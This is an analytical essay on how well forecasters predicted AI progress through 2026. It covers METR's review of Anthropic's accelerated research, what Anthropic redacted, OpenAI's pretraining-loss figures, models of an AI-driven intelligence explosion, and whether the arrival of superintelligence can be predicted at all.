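Three months later the group found that it had underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. On this measure, progress was now five months ahead of the scenario instead of behind it.

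How surprising this is depends on METR's estimate, which was imprecise. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a twofold acceleration, measured in logarithms, its contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 2.4 at the high end of METR's range (threefold) and 1.2 at the low end (1.3-fold), and a factor of 1.2 would have left the model little to explain.

### Company leaders

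Company leaders made their boldest predictions in interviews and posts, often without defining their terms, and several of these predictions have failed. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In 2025 he said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure", but it had not arrived by early December 2026.

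In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. jessicata marked this false, but some of her readers pointed out that it was unclear whether Amodei meant all lines of code, useful code or code at Anthropic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts it as a miss, along with Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. By September 2026 it had scored only five predictions, and one had come true. It selects the most prominent predictions, so its count is weak evidence about forecasts in general. jessicata found that most of the predictions she checked about 2025 were too optimistic about AI, and noted that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future.

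Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview in March 2026 was about 16 hours at a 50 percent success rate but only about three at 80 percent, so whether he was right depends on how reliable the AI has to be. Marcus, a sceptic, predicted that no single system would do more than four tasks from a list of ten difficult ones by the end of 2025, and jessicata judged him correct.

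The leaders' most important forecasts are still open. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The LEAP experts were much more doubtful. On average, they gave a 23 percent chance that in 2030 the world would be closest to a "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI outcompetes every software engineer and invents cures for cancer. (They were choosing the closest of three scenarios, so this isn't the chance that everything in it happens.)

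Todd suggests that if company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will happen in six to 18 months. This rule seems about right for recent claims, but nobody knows whether it works over longer periods. If it did, Amodei's forecast of three years at most would imply a date between the end of 2027 and the end of 2033.

### Jobs and economic growth

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or total output by now. Amodei warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, which could still happen. The LEAP experts expect slower change. Their median forecast is that white-collar jobs in America will grow by 2 percent between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if the recent trend continued.

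AI revenue can boom while its economic effects stay small, because AI companies started from almost nothing. Even $100 billion a year is only about a third of a percent of America's yearly output, and some of it comes from customers abroad. But this also makes the successful forecasts less impressive, because someone who knew nothing about AI would have done just as well by assuming that the economy would carry on as usual.

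### What went wrong

The most common mistake seems to have been trusting an older, slower trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster pace would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the two trends.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts fit this explanation closely. The experts started from 1.5 hours in April 2026 and predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, about 8.4 months later. That is 1.2 doublings at about seven months each, which matches the doubling time METR first reported for the whole period since 2019. If they had used a doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to METR's figures for the years since 2024, they would have predicted nearly eight hours.

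Another mistake was to misread how benchmark scores rise. Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent. On many tests, the logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), rises more steadily than the score p itself. FrontierMath went from 2 percent in late November 2024 to 40 percent 13 months later. A straight line through those two scores reaches 66 percent in September 2026. Extending the odds instead, which had grown about 33-fold, gives 88 percent, much closer to the actual 94. (It's easy to choose the right curve afterwards, and Epoch AI's corrections may have helped the last score.)

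Superforecasters may also have relied on habits that had worked on other subjects. They earned their reputations mostly on questions about world politics, where things usually stay as they are. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that always predicted no change beat most individuals across all the questions, but it did terribly on AI.

The panel has changed its views slowly. In its first survey and again nine months later, it rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Superforecasters raised their ratings the most. In spring 2026, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the date experts forecast.

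The experts still expect AGI far later than the company leaders do. They gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if that happens, they expected the agreement to come around 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by the late 2050s.

### Was decentralisation to blame?

Most of the forecasters' large misses were in the same direction, which suggests a shared cause. If AI were hard to predict because so many groups work on it, forecasts should have been too high on some measures and too low on others. Forecasters also didn't need to know which group would succeed, because they were predicting the best result from any group.

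The developments that surprised forecasters also came from very few companies. OpenAI released the first reasoning models and announced the Navier–Stokes solution, and Anthropic built Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 error was about what was happening inside one company. Forecasters might have done better if they had seen those companies' internal results, but in that case they lacked access to a few developers rather than having too many to follow.

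### How much the scores can prove

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI rests partly on forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed. A forecast of 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030 was proved too low when AI scored 94 percent in 2026, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the end of 2030. Anyone who scores such forecasts early will therefore find mostly underestimates. The experts also predicted that by 2030 AI would use 7 percent of America's electricity and driverless cars would provide 20 percent of its ride-hailing trips, and both figures could still prove too high. Forecasts about the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and their record is more mixed.

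Many of the results also depend on one another. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 3 in 100,000. But better language models contributed to all four. If either all four had to happen or none, their joint probability could be as high as 2.3 percent, the lowest of the individual figures, which is still a bad miss but much less damning.

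The same problem affects comparisons between groups. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If those ratios are multiplied, the evidence favours the experts' judgement by about 65 to one, but by no more than about four to one if the four outcomes count as a single event.

Short-term accuracy is also weak evidence of who is right about the more distant future. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with participants' views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. The tournament's next deadline, in 2030, will be a more direct test. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a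 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent.

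## How much of what forecasters need to know is hidden inside companies?

Two of the most important pieces of evidence about the pace of AI progress in 2026 came from inside companies. Anthropic let METR examine its research and OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, but each company decided what outsiders could see and when.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested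 nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Those scores are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

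The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the uncertainty in the result. Other reasonable assumptions, for instance about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get most of the questions right, which makes it hard to tell how much better each new model is.

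When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

### Why public models suggest a slower pace

Anthropic's employees use new models before the public does, and the company never releases some of them. METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline by dating each model by when most employees got access to it.

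The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Including the newest ones also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

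Scores from a few public models can't show whether AI progress has sped up or just jumped once. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's old trend line. METR's graph shows AECI rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, which implies an old pace of about 15. If the pace changed that October, a model from March 2026 should be about 5.8 points above the old line, the same as after a one-off jump. By October 2026, the faster trend would be about 14 points above the old line, while the jump would still be only 5.8. Forecasters therefore need scores for the latest models to tell the two explanations apart, and outsiders get those scores last.

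The truth could also be a mixture of a jump and a faster pace. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well. dprkay tentatively concluded that Anthropic had recently reached twice its old pace, but had been closer to 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026.

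The internal models may not have been much better than the public ones. Two of them scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, and dprkay notes that this is only about three weeks of progress at the new pace. Outsiders also have to wait for a release, which puts them further behind. A hidden change of pace causes a larger forecasting error than a hidden model does. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace. A forecaster who sees every model three months late will be wrong by about three months, but one who doesn't know that the pace has doubled will be wrong by two years.

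### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 percent, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

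In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, Anthropic wouldn't produce better models 12 times as fast, because AI doesn't speed up every step. If half of the work on a model went 12 times faster and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before, the whole process would be only 1.8 times as fast.

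nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), has a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Progress on Epoch's index became about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but nostalgebraist says that this happened only because OpenAI sped up. Anthropic's pace doubled more than a year later. If AI assistance had given the whole field a second doubling, the frontier would now be moving about four times as fast as it did before 2024, which it isn't. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale training in reasoning, later than OpenAI did. The change is visible in Epoch's public scores, so nobody needed Anthropic's internal data to notice it.

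This is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The two accounts differ more about what should happen next. A better training method that arrived late would leave Anthropic at roughly twice its old pace, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should keep raising the pace. dprkay reads the graph as showing that the acceleration grew during 2026, which would favour AI as the cause, but this reading depends on a few models with large margins of error.

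Outsiders can't weigh all the alternative interpretations of the data because they don't know all of them. METR quoted the one an Anthropic researcher favoured, but it appears in the public version only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

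Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR didn't endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also noted two reasons for caution about that judgement. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

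The risk report Anthropic published in August shows how much a redacted version can leave out. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

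The difference between "just below two" and "two" matters under Anthropic's safety policy, though it hardly matters to a forecaster. One condition for what the policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress" is that Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

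Some of the acceleration was already public. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, since six weeks earlier, in a document about Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. Outsiders had also made inferences, several of which appear in METR's *Notes*, a list of its rougher research updates. In July, for example, Thomas Kwa used Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code a day as before AI to argue that coding agents alone plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. But outsiders could make such estimates only because Anthropic had chosen to publish the figures behind them.

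### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI was more open about pretraining loss. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage. He wants developers to base common limits on loss. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the disclosure "great and rare transparency".

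OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported that an unreleased model has reached 0.732, in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of 37 percent, and the unreleased model gives it 48 percent.

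In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speed-up at four to ten times. The change is striking because, if effective compute grows at a steady rate, scaling laws predict that loss will fall by a little less each year.

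Part of the change could come from how OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI says its sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how it splits text into pieces, and nobody outside the company knows whether it adjusted the figures for this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions both problems and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that. OpenAI changed how it splits text nearly two years before the break, so that change can't easily explain a sudden fall in 2026.

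### A faster pace or a backlog?

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw offers a less dramatic explanation. gw says it was widely known that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when the trend changed. OpenAI could have fixed its problems, applied all the improvements that had accumulated in the meantime, and drawn on computing power it hadn't been able to use before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another large training run, since outsiders think these usually take three or four months. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have discussed it as the default explanation.

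The early figures fit this account. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If OpenAI stalled and then caught up, the average over both periods is a better guide to the future than either period alone. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the unreleased model in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.18, or 0.048 a year. The recent pace is about three times this average, compared with about seven times the pace before it.

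Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The unreleased model's loss is 0.732, and the estimate of when loss would fall to that range depends heavily on the choice of trend.

| Trend | Fall in loss per year | Wait to reach 0.70 | Wait to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.048 | 8 months | 13 months |
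| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 17 months | 28 months |

Anthropic's figures offer a partial test, because Anthropic hadn't stalled in the same way. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to Pachocki. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests that part of the difference comes from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

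This is what we would expect if a backlog explains much of OpenAI's sudden change. But the backlog wouldn't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster, so some of the acceleration may be real. The two companies measured loss on different data, so we can't compare their figures directly, and a smaller change at Anthropic is harder to distinguish from noise.

### Why capability scores show no such break

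If OpenAI's models suddenly got much better at predicting text, we might expect their test scores to jump too. METR found no such jump at that time in Epoch's index or in its own METR Capability Index. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a note of 5 December. Techkoll describes it as a hypothesis that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

They think test scores depend both on how well the underlying model predicts text, which loss measures, and on how well the model uses additional output, for example by reasoning at length before answering. The indices let models write as much as they need, so a model can score higher by improving at either. The balance between the two has varied over time at OpenAI. Capability scores could therefore have risen steadily from 2024 to 2026 even if most of the gains came first from better reasoning and later from better pretraining.

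GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. If these are scores on Epoch's index, which has recently risen by 14 points a year, the difference equals about 19 months of progress. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which developers reward a model for good answers. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning because developers measure it before that stage.

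Kaplan makes the same point about loss in general. He considers it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be straight after pretraining, but he thinks it misses much of what makes models capable. Someone who had followed only OpenAI's loss from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped, even though reasoning models made AI far better at mathematics and programming in that period.

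A test that limits how much a model can do before answering might reveal more. Epoch AI studied four measures, and only WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch thinks developers may have neglected this kind of task in recent reinforcement learning. That would fit METR's idea that much of the progress of those years came from better use of long, flexible attempts. It would be useful to know whether scores on such tests jumped in 2026, when loss began to fall faster.

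### What the companies don't know either

Outsiders can measure what released models do, and they noticed both the arrival of reasoning models and Anthropic's faster progress in public scores. They can't easily tell why progress sped up, or whether it has sped up again since the last release. Insiders have more evidence, including results from unreleased models and estimates of how much each new method helps. Only a few companies hold this information, and their secrecy is now a bigger obstacle to forecasting the next year or two than the number of groups doing AI research.

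But insiders disagree about what their evidence means. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's employees did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. McCandlish, who could see everything METR saw, said AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much".

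They are also unsure whether the acceleration will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" that it might soon. Nobody at Anthropic has seen how the pace of research changes once AI can do that.

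Loss figures have a similar limitation. OpenAI can see loss falling before anyone else does, but this doesn't tell it what a model will be able to do at a given loss. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki's forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is a judgement based on what happened at higher losses, and publishing more data wouldn't let anyone calculate the answer instead.

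METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and its range still leaves a lot of uncertainty about dates. A milestone four years away at the company's old pace would be about three years away at 1.3 times that pace and 16 months away at three times that pace.

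## Can the arrival of superintelligence be predicted even in principle?

Even if one company developed all the world's frontier AI and published everything it knew, forecasters still couldn't know what its researchers had yet to discover, or how much AI would speed up its own development. People might also disagree about what counts as superintelligence, and their reactions to a forecast could change when superintelligence arrives.

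### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that nobody can predict the course of history. He was arguing against thinkers such as Karl Marx, who claimed to have found laws of historical development. According to McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper's 1957 summary of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
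2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no theory of history that makes predictions as physics does.

The second step matters most. Popper's reason for it was that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". If physicists could state next year's discovery now, they would already have made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

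Popper ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. In a passage that appears in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he accepted that economists can predict that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". Some readers have gone further and taken him to rule out all long-range forecasting. The journalist Samuel Brittan, whom the publisher Routledge quotes, wrote in 2005 that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". Popper's narrower argument still applies to AI forecasts, because new knowledge affects AI a great deal.

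But Popper's argument applies to the content of a discovery, not its timing. The LEAP experts, for example, could estimate AI's chance of solving a Millennium problem without knowing the proof. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people in the early twentieth century who expected television without knowing how to build it. Its main objection is that Popper's second step is true only by definition. A professor could tell a class that nobody can know the answers to exam questions they don't know the answers to. That is true, but doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

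Another of Popper's arguments is more of a problem for forecasters. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, whereas a trend in society lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the trends of his day and couldn't foresee how much farming would improve. Forecasters can deal with this by stating their conditions, for instance that spending on chips keeps growing. Popper allowed such conditional predictions, but somebody still has to judge how likely the conditions are to hold.

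Ignorance of future discoveries also makes it hard to know how much work remains. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that knowing AGI is decades away requires knowing which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find. Its example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They achieved it two years later. Wright's estimate was 25 times too long even though nobody was hiding anything from him about his own project, but one gloomy remark doesn't show how often insiders are wrong.

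### When AI improves AI

Feedback makes dates uncertain even if no single discovery matters much. Eth and Davidson (2025) explain this feedback with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought. One AI writes one research paper a month, and after two months and two papers, its methods are efficient enough to run two copies on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, so progress is slowing down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress is speeding up.

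Suppose the first doubling of AI's capability takes 12 months and each later one takes *f* times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

12 × (1 − f^n) / (1 − f) months,

or simply 12n months if f is exactly 1.

| f | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Equivalent returns to research (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 54 months | 59 months | 1.47 |
| 0.9 | 78 months | 105 months | 1.18 |
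| 1.0 | 120 months | 240 months | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 191 months | 687 months | 0.88 |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as capable by this measure, and raising f from 0.9 to 1.1 delays the tenth by more than nine years. If f is below 1, the formula gives infinite progress in a finite time, after 60 months when f is 0.8 and 120 months when it is 0.9. Physical limits would prevent that, but nobody knows how far above human ability they lie.

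The last column uses the quantity that researchers try to measure, the returns to research effort, r. This is the number of times AI software doubles in capability when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of the software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Once AI does all the research, the workforce also doubles each time, so

f = 2^(1/r) / 2.

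If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, 1.4, with a 90 percent interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a kind of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson then adjust upwards because these figures leave out improvements made after training and new abilities. Their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4, "with high uncertainty".

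The range of r for image recognition alone makes a predicted date almost useless. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take three years when r is 2.4 and nearly 25 years when r is 0.8. Eth and Davidson's upward adjustments to r are also rough. For example, they suggest that improvements after training might double r, based partly on what Anthropic called an informal estimate.

Newer work also supports this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months. Davidson is one of the paper's many authors, so it isn't entirely independent of the earlier estimate, but the others come from more than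 one camp and include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Pachocki.

Observing the first few doublings wouldn't quickly show what f is. After two doublings, progress would be 1.56 times as fast as at the start if f is 0.8, and 1.23 times if f is 0.9. The gap between those figures is much smaller than METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic, which was 1.3 to 3 times.

### Limited chips and slow experiments

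The calculation so far assumes that research grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Past progress came while the supply of chips was growing quickly, and Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the apparent progress in algorithms may have depended on that growth. Epoch AI warned, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that an acceleration driven by software could last only until compute ran short.

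How soon that happens depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers and chips matter equally at first, and the number of AI researchers then grows a millionfold while the number of chips stays the same. Under the standard formula, research speeds up about 250,000-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, it can never become more than twice as fast, however many researchers there are.

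Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more compute the companies used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips. But leading models grew enormously over that period, so a full-scale test came to require more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of near-frontier experiments instead of the amount of compute, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

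The two versions use the same 27 observations but give opposite answers about whether an intelligence explosion is plausible, and Whitfill and Wu don't know which is right. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that experiments use more compute than final training runs. It matters most for the second version, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance.

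An intermediate assumption is enough to reverse Eth and Davidson's conclusion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes about two thirds of research output to compute and one third to researchers, which cuts the effective returns to about a third. Dividing the range of 1.2 to 1.9 by three gives an r between 0.4 and 0.63. Each doubling would then take 1.5 to 2.8 times as long as the one before, and progress would soon become very slow.

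Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers may not need full-scale tests, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that if the best models keep growing, researchers may learn less and less about them from small experiments. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* adds that σ describes how researchers and chips combine at one moment, whereas the question is how progress builds on itself over time.

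Slow experiments are a separate problem. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose f is 0.8 and every doubling needs a new training run of at least three months. If the first doubling takes 12 months, this minimum delays the tenth doubling by less than three months, although progress can no longer become infinitely fast. If the first doubling would take only one month without the minimum, as in some of Eth and Davidson's examples, ten doublings take 30 months instead of four and a half. Developers might avoid some of the delay by training more efficiently or by improving an existing model instead of starting again.

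Full openness would help with some of this. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI that does research, which would allow better estimates of r. Randomly assigning different compute budgets to research teams would help too. But these methods would measure r and σ for today's research, which is done mostly by people, and either value could change once AI had taken over the research.

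### No agreed finishing line

Even after the event, people may disagree about when superintelligence arrived, because definitions differ. Most require AI to exceed the best individual humans at almost all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), instead describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people. That is a much higher standard, since a large organisation can do many things no individual can.

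How much the choice of definition affects the date depends on f. Suppose one definition needs ten doublings and another needs 20. In the table, their dates are less than six months apart at an f of 0.8, so the argument over definitions would hardly matter, but they are 41 years apart at an f of 1.1.

The word "almost" also makes the arrival date ambiguous. Suppose AI surpasses the best people at 90 percent of intellectual tasks in 2029, 95 percent in 2031 and 99 percent in 2038. Observers who agree on all these facts could still give arrival dates nine years apart. AI's present abilities are about this uneven. AI has solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, yet Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people at OpenAI can complete in hours or days.

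A precise test makes a forecast easier to score but can change what is being forecast. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, as tested by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96 percent in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), but thought the definition so weak that the forecast meant little for policy. Asking when most experts will agree that AGI exists, as LEAP does, avoids this problem but makes the forecast partly about experts' opinions.

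Yudkowsky makes the related claim that no sign of AGI's approach will persuade everybody. He draws a comparison with a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people respond to a fire alarm because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects the signs of AGI to be like smoke under a door, which people can always explain away. When a computer won at chess, for example, many concluded that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought.

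Events since 2017 mostly support him. He predicted that sceptics would still be saying that AI couldn't write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and experts' predictions of when AGI will arrive still differ by decades. Anthropic defined a kind of alarm in advance, a doubling in the pace of its progress, and by November people disagreed about whether the pace had doubled.

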